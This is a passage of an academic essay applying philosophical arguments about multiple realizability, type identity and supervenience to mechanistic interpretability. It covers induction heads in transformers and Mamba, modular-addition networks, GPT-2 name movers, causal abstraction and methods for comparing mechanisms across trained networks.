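The conclusion follows, since b has R without being a K. But one pair of components rules out only the kinds that the two don't share. If a is an attention head and b is a state-space layer, then R is neither of those kinds, but it could still be identical to a more general kind that includes both components. To show that R is not identical to any kind, one would have to show that no kind includes all and only the components with R.

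### Octopuses and cheques

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that if pain were a brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical-chemical state when they feel pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. Any extraterrestrial animal that felt pain would have to be in it too.

Putnam accepted that evolution might have arrived at the same physical basis for pain more than once, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eye structures from different kinds of cells. But the identity theorists of the time made their claim about every psychological state, so a single exception would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one state, such as hunger, would be an exception.

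Putnam's argument therefore rests on a prediction about what biologists will find. An interpretability researcher can also make a narrower claim than Putnam's opponents did, by proposing an identity for one role at a time. A counterexample to the identity for induction would then not refute the one for name-moving.

*Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) extended the argument from psychology to the other sciences outside physics. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or". The list would also have to cover exchanges in monetary systems that could exist but don't, because a law has to hold for those too. Likewise,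 a kind that is identical to the induction role must include the realizers in networks that nobody has trained.

The argument from variation easily refutes any claim that identifies a role with a location. A claim that identifies a role with a kind of component is much harder to refute, because one must show that something playing the role isn't of that kind. The argument doesn't affect token identity. Fodor accepted the corresponding claim about the mind, that every psychological event is some physical event. He pointed out that varied realizers can support this claim as well as uniform ones, provided that they share the properties that determine the role.

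### Do the components have the same role?

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that philosophers made multiple realization look common by describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. An octopus and a human are both hungry if "hungry" just means looking for food, but they look for different foods in different ways. If we ignore those differences, we should also ignore comparable differences between their brains, and then the two animals may share a brain state. If we count the brain differences, we should also treat octopus hunger and human hunger as different mental states. In either case, each mental state has one kind of realizer.

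Bechtel and Mundale support this with examples of how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century map of the cortex drew on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same number in each. Brain-imaging studies average activity over many people. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if brains varied as much as Putnam's followers suppose, little would remain after the averaging.

Changing how finely we describe the role or the mechanism can likewise remove variation in how networks fill the same role. In modular addition, networks whose first-layer inputs form a disc and networks whose inputs form a torus both give the right answer the highest logit. If we describe the role more finely, to include how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others for each pair of numbers, the networks may no longer share it, because disc networks do less well on numbers nearly opposite each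 other on a circle. If we instead describe the mechanism more coarsely, as narrowing down the answer on several circles and combining the results, both kinds of network have the same mechanism.

The same objection applies to induction. Small Mamba networks did worse than attention networks at associative recall, and anyone who counts that gap as a difference in role can deny that Mamba and the transformer share a role.

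The best way to answer the objection that the variation comes from describing the role too coarsely is to describe the role as finely as possible and see whether the mechanisms still differ. Bubble sort and merge sort work differently but return the same list for every input, so no finer description of what they return will separate them. The recurrent network and the chain that He and colleagues constructed are a similar pair. In these cases, a coarse description of behaviour can't be the source of the variation. It is less clear that ordinary training produces such pairs. McCann's retrained bracket-tracking transformers behave almost identically, but nobody has shown that their mechanisms differ.

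Modular addition sets an exact standard, which is the correct answer for every pair of numbers. Networks with a disc and networks with a torus can both meet it, so we can say they fill the same role without loosening the standard. Requiring the correct answer to outscore the others by a certain margin would define a different role.

It is also unclear what makes two descriptions equally fine-grained. In the blog post *What is “the grain problem”?*, Aizawa easily orders psychological kinds from broad to narrow (pain, vertebrate pain, mammalian pain, human pain). He cannot find a matching series for brains that is broad enough at one end to include octopuses and narrow enough at the other to single out one person at one moment. He adds that Bechtel and Mundale seem to guarantee a single kind of realizer at every level, which would be a major finding if true. For networks, one can at least write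 down such a series, from "component that looks up a record" through "attention head that matches shifted keys" to a full list of weights. Experiments can then test whether each narrower version of a role corresponds to a narrower kind of component.

*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that the brain areas they compare are homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. The relevant test is whether traits that evolved independently have similar realizers. Networks trained from different seeds come closer to providing that test because neither inherits its weights from the other, although they share an architecture and a data source. Llamba, which learned to imitate Llama, is more like a species that inherited its brain areas.

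Bechtel and Mundale make a good point about purposes in the abstract of their later journal article, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), when they attribute the appeal of multiple realizability partly to a failure to consider why scientists classify brain states and psychological states as they do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and they would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. A researcher can often treat an induction head and Mamba's layer 17 as the same when predicting how a model continues a repeated phrase, but not when trying to erase one stored record and keep the others.

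### Is there one kind that covers every realizer?

Two components with the same role may also belong to the same kind under a more abstract description. The kind might be a subspace of activations rather than a single neuron, and a researcher can match such subspaces across seeds after a rotation. Or it might be an algorithm, such as storing B under A and looking up B when A appears again.

Putnam suggested that pain is an abstract kind of state, a functional state of the whole organism defined by how probable it makes various behaviours and further states, given the organism's sensory inputs. This still identifies pain with a type of state, so his argument counts only against identities with physical-chemical kinds. He also warned that if brain-state theorists allow other sorts of states, their hypothesis is empty until they specify which ones.

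McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, raise a related objection to Bechtel and Mundale. Suppose someone identifies executive function with activity in the prefrontal cortex, and then finds an artificial network that also has executive function. To save the identity, they could define "prefrontal cortex" as whatever carries out executive function. But a prefrontal cortex defined this way could consist of neurons or silicon, so it would be the sort of abstract state that Putnam and Fodor had in mind. McGrath and Russin call this a pyrrhic victory for the identity theory.

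An abstract kind is therefore worth proposing only if a component could have the role without belonging to the kind. In modular addition, the map from a torus to a circle fails this condition, because every network that adds with circular embeddings must compute it.

McCracken and colleagues' simple neuron is a better candidate. Simple neurons can form either a disc or a torus, but a network could in principle add without them. Zhong and colleagues left for later study some accurate networks without circular embeddings, which may turn out to be counterexamples. Simple neurons are also not sufficient for adding correctly, so they are at most part of the kind. A network could have them in its first layer and still give wrong answers if later layers combined their outputs badly.

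John Bickle's best-known argument about memory has a similar limitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice use the same molecular signalling pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones, although their nervous systems are very different. Aizawa replied that the pathway's proteins, and the genes for them, vary between species. Even if they didn't, shared components would not show that two systems combine them in the same way.

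For induction, "stores B under A and looks it up when A returns" is a more promising kind. It covers both the transformer's pair of heads and Mamba's layer 17. It is also narrower than the role, since a head that found B by arithmetic on positions would have the role without belonging to the kind. The comparison between transformers and Mamba therefore does not refute this identity, but finding a trained network that relied on position arithmetic would.

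### Identity within one architecture

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 by comparing pain to a lottery's winning number. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem to conflict until we add that there is one winning number per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain might be one kind of state in humans and another in molluscs. The premise that every bearer of a role would be of the same kind then has to cover only the bearers within a given species.

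Jaegwon Kim developed this into a theory of local reductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the form of the laws he had in mind, which for a component x of a network would be:

if x belongs to a network of architecture S, then x has R if and only if x is of kind K.

Each architecture can have its own K. Defenders of this view often cite temperature, which is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas but something else in a solid or a plasma. Physicists still regard the explanation of temperature as a successful reduction.

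Relative identity works well for the disc and the torus. Networks that add the two embeddings mostly form discs, and networks that concatenate them mostly form tori. A researcher knows the design before training and can therefore use the identity to predict which shape the next run will probably form. Both patterns have exceptions, however, so they don't support a strict "if and only if".

It is harder to apply to language models. One could say that the induction role belongs to shifted-key heads in transformers and to layers with a convolution and a state in Mamba. But in some hybrid models, attention and recurrent layers both contribute to the same look-up, so specifying the architecture does not tie the role to one kind of component. The other direction of the "if and only if" is also doubtful, because Nano-12B-v2 and Nano-9B-v2 have the same kind of recurrent layer, but only Nano-9B-v2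 showed signs of using it for the look-up.

A defender could respond by narrowing S further, to one model or one training run. That might not be enough, because a role can pass from one head to another after an ablation, and perhaps during training. Ned Block objected to the same move in psychology because sufficiently narrow kinds leave few generalisations across realizers. If S contains only one network at one checkpoint, the claim is no more informative than a token identity.

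Bickle answers this objection with the example of temperature. The molecules in a gas can have the same mean energy in indefinitely many arrangements, so even a single sample of gas realizes its temperature in different ways from moment to moment. Physicists don't give each arrangement its own law, but that is because all the arrangements have the same mean energy. The example therefore supports looking for a more abstract kind within an architecture rather than narrowing the architecture until the variation disappears.

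### Identity with a list

Another way to save type identity is to let K be a disjunction, such as "disc or torus". A long enough disjunction will always fit, but Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc.

Fodor's reason was that a scientific kind is something that appears in laws, and joining two laws with "or" doesn't produce a third. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Fodor admitted that this reasoning is somewhat circular, since he had no account of laws that didn't rely on kinds.

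"Disc or torus" is much better than Fodor's example, because simple neurons form both shapes. But then being formed by simple neurons is what the two shapes have in common, so we could replace the list with "layer of simple neurons".

For induction, a list would start with "shifted-key head, or Mamba layer with a convolution". Mamba networks without a convolution learned associative treecall with a different division of labour, so a list covering retrieval in general would need another entry for them, and probably more for each new architecture. If the defender fixes the list in advance, the claim is a real prediction, but new architectures appear so often that the claim is unlikely to last. No training run can refute the claim if the defender instead adds an entry whenever someone discovers a new realizer.

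### Jade

Kim argued in a 1992 paper that multiple realization is a problem even for people who reject type identity. His example is jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Suppose a geologist tests many samples of jade and finds that they all have some property. If every sample happened to be jadeite, the tests give no good reason to expect the same of nephrite. For Kim, this makes "jade" a poor scientific kind, because findings about some of its members don't reliably carry over to the rest. If pain has different physical realizers in different species, findings about human pain may not carry over to octopuses either.

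Kim also argued that scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers, and that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer. Instances with different realizers would therefore belong to different kinds. Colin Klein similarly pointed out that few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass.

Some findings about networks probably don't generalize from one realization to another, just as a finding about jadeite may not hold for nephrite, though both are jade. A researcher who confirmed in a hundred transformers that deleting one record leaves the others intact should not expect the same in Mamba, where all the records share one state. Likewise, the errors a network with a disc makes when only one frequency is left are a poor guide to what a network with a torus would do.

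Other findings do carry over. Changing the first A disrupts copying in Mamba's layer 17, as it should in a head that matches shifted keys, because both components find B through its link to A. A defender of type identity can argue that this shared step defines the kind.

Lawrence Shapiro turned this into a dilemma for believers in multiple realization. If two realizers share the causal properties that matter for a role, they don't count as different realizations. If they don't share them, the only generalisations that cover both are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. For networks, a dull generalisation would be that ablating an induction component makes a model worse at continuing repeated sequences, which follows almost directly from what we mean by the role.

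Aizawa replied that realizers can differ in ways that compensate for each other, so that the result is exactly the same. For example, a head that gives a name half as much attention as another head does, but writes it twice as strongly, makes the same contribution to the name's logit. This shows that the roles can be identical, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ in an important way, since a trade-off between attention and writing strength looks like ordinary variation among name movers.

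Fodor had published a more general answer before Kim's paper. Things with very different physical structures always have some properties in common, and he saw no reason why laws shouldn't connect some of those properties. He later defended this view against Kim, and Loewer (2009) takes its title, *Why is there anything except physics?*, from a question he asked in that defense. Training could produce such regularities in networks. Text contains many repeated phrases, and a network that learns to continue them predicts text better, whatever parts it uses. "Language models trained on ordinary text develop a component with the induction role" could therefore be true across architectures even if the components shared no mechanism, and it wouldn't be trivial, because it could have turned out false.

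Fodor also expected the laws of psychology and economics to have exceptions, which scientists would explain by looking at the realizers. The comparison between Mamba and transformers fits this well. Both retrieve a value when its key comes up again, but Mamba makes more mistakes, perhaps because of its shared state. One can accept the generalisation and explain its exceptions separately for each architecture. But a researcher who wants to know the effect of intervening inside the component still needs to know which realizer it is.

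### How far a role limits its realizers

Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that Putnam made a worse bet than he realised, because a function restricts what can perform it. Philosophers' favourite examples tend to have one simple job, whereas neurons send electrical signals and also respond to gases and other diffusing chemicals. The brain's metabolism is also closely linked to how it processes information. A replacement part would have to do all of this fast enough.

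Cao uses the brain's colour to show how strong the restriction might be. Being greyish pink has no function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. A green working copy may therefore be impossible given the chemistry of our world. So a property can be irrelevant to a function even though every possible realizer must have it.

This argument applies mainly to whole minds. For very specific capacities under restricted conditions, Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization, because far fewer properties matter. Task roles such as modular addition and copying a repeated token are specific in this way, so Cao's argument gives little reason to expect a single realizer for either. The evidence from trained networks suggests that there is more than one.

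Even a narrow role imposes some limits. A component can't retrieve B by matching A unless something has first joined B to A. But the limit is loose, since either a head or a convolution can do the joining.

The limits may tighten when a component has several roles. The heads that predict repeated tokens can also supply a pointer in indirect object identification, and a replacement would have to do both jobs. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations for small networks trained on several logic gates at once, which fits this idea. Researchers could test it more directly by training some networks on one task and others on many, then comparing how much the realizers of a shared role vary between seeds in each group.

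### Whether researchers can ignore the realizers

Many philosophers have argued that because different parts can play the same role in a mind, the details of any particular part don't matter. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this conclusion to argue that psychologists could learn little from neural networks, since a network would at best be one more implementation of a mind. McGrath and Russin argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. Multiple realizability may show that psychological kinds are not brain kinds, but it has no bearing on how researchers should discover them.

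Their example is chess. People can play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces look like, but for someone working out the rules by watching a game, the similar look of the front-row pieces suggests that they all move the same way. This clue is useful even though other chess sets might not provide it.

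Interpretability researchers are in the second position, because they have no list of a network's task roles. They also can't identify a component's role from the network's outputs alone, so they have to intervene on the component, which means studying a realizer. Findings about one realizer can then suggest what to look for in another. For instance, the discovery that a transformer joins A to B before it retrieves B gives researchers a reason to look for a joining step in Mamba, and they have found one in its convolution.

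McGrath and Russin point out that the opposite inference fails too. Bechtel and Mundale argued that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and that since it clearly is relevant, multiple realization must be false. But neuroscience could be relevant either way. Similarly, research on transformers helped people understand Mamba, but this does not show that the two architectures realize induction in the same way.

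## What a supervenience-based ascription says and what it leaves open

One can doubt that a task role is identical to any kind of component and still hold that facts about a network determine which role each component has. This weaker claim is compatible with variation between training runs. But readers can easily read too much into it, partly because researchers rarely state it in full.

### One ascription written out

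Take head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues found. A full ascription of its role has two parts:

- In GPT-2 small, with its released weights and no intervention active, head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name to the output. The task is to give that name a higher logit than the subject's, and the inputs are sentences from Wang and colleagues' fifteen templates.
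- Necessarily, any component with the same place in a network with the same weights and wiring has the same role on the same task and inputs.

The first part specifies a component, a network, a task and a range of inputs, and it rests on experiments. The second part is the supervenience claim. If f is the function that assigns a role to each base state, the whole ascription is

f(W, 9.9, T, D) = name mover,

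where W stands for the weights and wiring, T for the task and its standard of correctness, and D for the distribution of inputs. The usual short form, "head 9.9 is a name mover", leaves W, T and D to the context.

### Copies, symmetries and fine-tuning

The ascription applies to every exact copy of the network. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same W, so a finding about head 9.9 in one copy holds in all of them without new experiments. A compressed copy with rounded weights is a different base state, so the ascription doesn't cover it.

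A copy that differs only by a symmetry needs one more premise. Suppose someone swaps heads 9.9 and 9.3. The weights are no longer in the same places, so the claim about W doesn't apply as it stands. But head 9.3 in the new network passes every test that head 9.9 passed in the old one. If g is a change of this sort and c is a component, then

f(gW, g(c), T, D) = f(W, c, T, D).

The same holds for a rotation of the residual stream, but not for every change that preserves the network's outputs. If two heads in a layer always attended to the same tokens, we could move part of one head's output to the other. The network would compute the same function, but neither head would make the same contribution as before, so g(c) would not refer to anything.

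A network retrained from another seed has different weights, so the ascription leaves open whether it has a name mover.

The ascription also doesn't imply that a slightly fine-tuned network keeps the role. Supervenience rules out a difference in role without a difference in the base, but it allows a small difference in the base to make a large difference to the role. The mathematics of the network, rather than supervenience, often gives good reason to expect small changes to be harmless. For example, if a head scores the right name 2 points above the only alternative, the softmax gives that name 88% of the attention, and if fine-tuning cuts the lead to 1.9, it still gets 87%. But many small changes can add up to a large one, so a researcher has to repeat the tests after fine-tuning. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that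 explaining a system's behaviour across further training generally requires taking account of how the system learns.

### What could refute the claim

Different realizers in different runs are compatible with supervenience, but they are not evidence for it. Only two cases with the same base state and different roles could refute it. Runs from different seeds practically never end with the same weights, so comparing them could not reveal such a pair, whatever roles their components had. Since the comparison could not have refuted supervenience, it does not support it.

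Training more networks cannot establish a supervenience claim, because the claim also covers networks that nobody has trained. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* points out, such a claim is not a report that two sets of properties happen to go together at some time or place.

To refute the claim, a researcher could load the same weights twice, run the same tests on the same inputs and get different results. The researcher would probably suspect that something unlisted differed, such as dropout being active the second time or the hardware rounding numbers differently, and would then have to add that fact to the base or give up the claim. Since weights and inputs determine every activation, a base that includes all the weights and inputs leaves little chance of refuting the claim.

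Claims about smaller bases are riskier and more useful. One such claim might be that head 9.9's role depends only on its own weights and those of the heads that supply its queries. To test this, one could keep those weights, change the rest of the network and see whether the head still moves names. If it doesn't, the claim is false. If it still moves them after many different changes, there is some reason to believe the claim, which covers many more networks than exact copies of GPT-2 small.

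If the base is coarse enough, heads from two training runs can match on it, so even a comparison between seeds can refute the claim. For example, the base might be that an earlier head marks the repeated name and that the later head avoids the marked name and copies the other. If the later heads in both runs matched in this respect but only one moved names, the role would not supervene on that base.

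### Covariation without an explanation

Even a true supervenience claim may explain very little. Bennett traces this complaint to the philosophers Simon Blackburn, Terence Horgan and Jaegwon Kim. They worried that supervenience might only indicate that one set of facts determines another, and not be the determination relation itself. We learn from the claim about head 9.9 that the weights and the other base facts fix its role, but not why they do.

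Supervenience can hold without determination. Everything supervenes on itself, but nothing has a property because it has that property. Facts that could not have been otherwise supervene on anything. In Bennett's example, 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the sum cannot differ. Similarly, the softmax makes every attention head's weights add up to 1. Since no two heads can differ in this total, it supervenes on the day of the week they were trained, even though the day does not explain it.

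Listing all the weights would not supply the missing explanation. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own as an explanation of the model's behaviour. They want a mechanistic explanation, which identifies a system's parts, what the parts do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

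Realization helps with this. We define a role by what its bearer does, and a component realizes the role if its properties and surroundings make it do that. Once we know how the weights lead head 9.9 to attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary", we also know why every exact copy is a name mover, because a name mover is just a head that does this. But calling the head a realizer does not explain how the weights produce this behavior. We also need a criterion for when a network carries out a particular step.

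### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* offers such a criterion. It treats the network and a proposed algorithm each as a set of interdependent variables, and the test is whether interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

To state the criterion, let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

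τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run gives the values that all the variables take. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input consists of two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Let each item be 0 or 1. The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ in the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A slightly simplified version of their network computes

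h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|.

The map translates h₁ and h₂ together into B₁, which is 1 if they are equal. It translates h₃ and h₄ into B₂ in the same way, and y = 0 into "yes".

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches. The four neurons have the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, so y = 1 and the answer is "no". Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), which are 1 and 0, makes y = |1 − 1| = 0, so the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm predicts the same change, because B₁ is now 0 and B₂ was already 0. The map is correct if the predictions hold for all such interchange interventions on B₁, on B₂ and on both together.

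A wrong map can fail this test. Suppose someone translates h₁ alone into B₁. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match but h₁ is 0, as it was on the original input. Replacing h₁ therefore changes nothing, and the network still outputs "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes".

The correct map explains why these weights give h₁ and h₂ their role. Weights of 1 and −1 leave both neurons at zero exactly when the first two items are equal, and the rest of the network uses only the sum h₁ + h₂. Any network with these weights must therefore carry B₁ in these neurons.

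Trained networks rarely divide this neatly into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on a version of this task, where no direct assignment of neurons to variables worked until a layer's activation space was rotated. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers recode the network's states in any reversible way before grouping them into variables. Two training runs could then implement the same algorithm through different recodings.

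### Maps that fit any algorithm

Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows that allowing any reversible recoding is too permissive. In it, a circuit for the same task has two internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses it. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four items at once and copies to the output. This circuit doesn't seem to check each pair and then compare the results.

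But B₁ can also be defined as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair matches, as the algorithm requires. Interventions work too. Changing B₁ while keeping B₂ the same requires changing both D₁ and D₂, and since D₂ is the final answer, the output changes as predicted. The prediction succeeds because the recoding itself computes the new answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen with almost any network. Take a network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. Some reversible recoding will make the algorithm pass every interchange intervention if four further conditions hold:

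- one could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the activations at each layer identify the input, so a complicated enough recoding can compute the algorithm's variables from them. After an intervention, the recoding can supply an activation that produces the required answer.

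Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that one can often find such recodings in practice. They used an algorithm for indirect object identification whose one intermediate variable records whether the names occur in the order A B A or A B B. With a reversible eight-layer network trained as the recoding, the algorithm correctly predicted the result of nearly every intervention on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even when the model still had its random initial weights. The model only began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Linear recodings gave near-perfect predictions only in the fully trained model.

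A network with random weights can't identify indirect objects, so the recoding must have supplied much of the solution. Sutter and colleagues measured success on held-out examples, so an ordinary train-test split does not expose the problem. Some recodings were hard to learn, however. On the task of comparing two pairs, an algorithm whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first item predicted only about half the results correctly. The theorem guarantees that a recoding exists, but it does not guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data.

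If every recoding were acceptable, every retrained network would implement every algorithm for its task, at least under the theorem's conditions. Finding the same algorithm in two seeds would then be no evidence for universality.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but researchers may then miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The problem may be less pressing for language models. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but as of 2025 they knew of no causal variable found to be encoded that way in a pretrained large language model.

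### Prediction as a test of the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. We can use even a contrived recoding to control the network through the algorithm's variables, and to change one variable without disturbing the others. If we only want to explain the network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, they think it is hard to see what more we could demand. So they are inclined to count any map that passes as showing that the network implements the algorithm.

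Usually, though, we also want to predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds at comparing pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm above. If the child can tell "up" from "down", we should expect the child to compare pairs of arrows correctly too. A contrived map wouldn't support that prediction, because it may have nothing to do with how the system handles new items. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. This helped them predict how the models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

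This reply keeps the definition of implementation permissive but restricts which implementations count as explanatory. It gives no general rule for choosing maps, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between, for example, brains and artificial networks. It also makes the range of inputs in an ascription more important. A map that works on fifteen templates supports a claim about those templates only, so a researcher who wants to claim more has to test other kinds of sentences.

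When comparing training runs, a researcher should therefore choose the class of maps before looking at the second network, and include that class in the ascription. The researcher can then fit the map on one kind of sentence and test it on another. As a control, the researcher can also fit the same class of maps to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the result is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

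### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm, which is difficult for most of what language models do. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying that interpretation. By "interpretation" they mean an algorithmic description at a chosen level of detail, and they define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

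Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. Their procedure, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Find the components of each model that don't belong to its circuit for the task. Altering them should leave the interpretation unchanged, so alter them in various ways to produce variants of each model.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Measure how well a linear map can turn each variant's activations into those of another, and score 1 if the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as to the second model's variant. Otherwise, score 0.
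3. Do the same with the models' places exchanged.
4. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, a variant of one should be as likely to resemble a variant of the other as another variant of its own model. About half of the 2n comparisons then score 1, so s/n and the congruity are both close to 1. If variants always resemble their own model more, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they resemble it more in three quarters of the comparisons, the congruity is 0.5. Rotating the residual stream does not affect the congruity, because the comparison allows linear maps.

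Sun and Toneva tested the procedure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so congruity also reflects how closely different algorithms are related.

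They then applied the procedure to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small were exceptions, with higher scores.

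These results agree with the earlier circuit analyses, but models from the same family also share much else, including training data and details of their architecture, and any of this could make their activations alike. Comparing seeds of one model would remove this confound, although the test would also need some seeds known to use a different algorithm. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text with its identification of parts of speech, congruity was 0.48 even though they had not selected tokens for which the two tasks seemed related.

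The procedure also depends on how much the variants differ. If the alterations are very slight, every variant will resemble its own model most, and two seeds with the same algorithm will appear to have different ones. Researchers also have to know which components are outside the circuit, which is uncertain because circuit searches may return different circuits for the same network.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds that show what similar activations can establish. Let d_interp be the distance between the sets of implementations of the two interpretations, so that a value near zero means they are nearly equivalent. Let d_repr be the distance between the two models' activations. Under their assumptions,

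(d_repr − e₁)/(λ + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + e₂.

Here e₁ and e₂ combine approximation errors with any difference between the models' outputs, and λ limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the activations. Each κ measures how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be.

A large difference in activations therefore counts against a shared interpretation, unless the error terms account for it. A small difference supports a shared interpretation only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. For a very abstract interpretation, such as "solves the task somehow", κ₁ and κ₂ are large because very different networks implement it. Sun and Toneva connect this to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. If every map is permitted, the set of implementations becomes as large as it can be, and similar activations are almost no evidence of a shared interpretation.

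### One network or a population

Interpretability researchers don't always distinguish claims about a single network from claims about networks in general. Trott borrows two terms from psychology to separate them, *idiographic* for research that describes an individual case and *nomothetic* for research that looks for generalisations. Listing the heads in a circuit by layer and number may be enough to describe one network. But the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so a researcher making a claim about other networks also has to say which networks it covers and what they are supposed to have in common.

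Trott argues that researchers would still need general claims even if automated tools let them analyse each new model, because they would need a way to describe how those models resemble or differ from one another. Without general claims, researchers also could not predict anything about a model before someone trains it.

A claim about one part of a network, such as head 9.9, needs evidence from interventions. Millière and Buckner compare reading information out of a network's activations to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. Successful decoding would not show that the pond represents the word. For an activation pattern to represent a feature, they require that it carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. A researcher can test all three in a name mover by replacing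 its output with its output on a sentence about other people. The model should then favour the particular wrong name that the replacement carries.

A claim about how a whole network performs a task needs more than separate results about its parts. Each part might do what the algorithm requires, but the parts might not combine as the algorithm specifies. A single map should therefore correctly predict the effects of changing the algorithm's variables, separately and together. The researcher also has to check that components outside the circuit contribute little, because otherwise the network may have another way of performing the task.

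A claim about a population starts from the same tests in every sampled network, with the same thresholds, and has to report the networks that fail. The population might be all runs that share an architecture, data source and settings. The share of those runs in which some component has role R is the probability

P(some component c has f(W, c, T, D) = R),

where the training procedure, with a random seed, produces W. Supervenience tells us that there is a function f, but not how often training produces weights to which f assigns the role. Only a sample of runs can provide evidence about that.

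The sample also limits how strong the claim can be. If all n randomly chosen runs have the role, one can be 95% confident only that the share of runs in the population that have it is above 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 55% for five runs (the number of GPT-2 seeds that He and colleagues compared), 72% for nine and 94% for fifty. These figures apply only to runs with the same architecture, data source and settings. Nobody has a random sample of language models in general because, as Trott points out, developers choose which models to train and release for their own scientific or commercial reasons.
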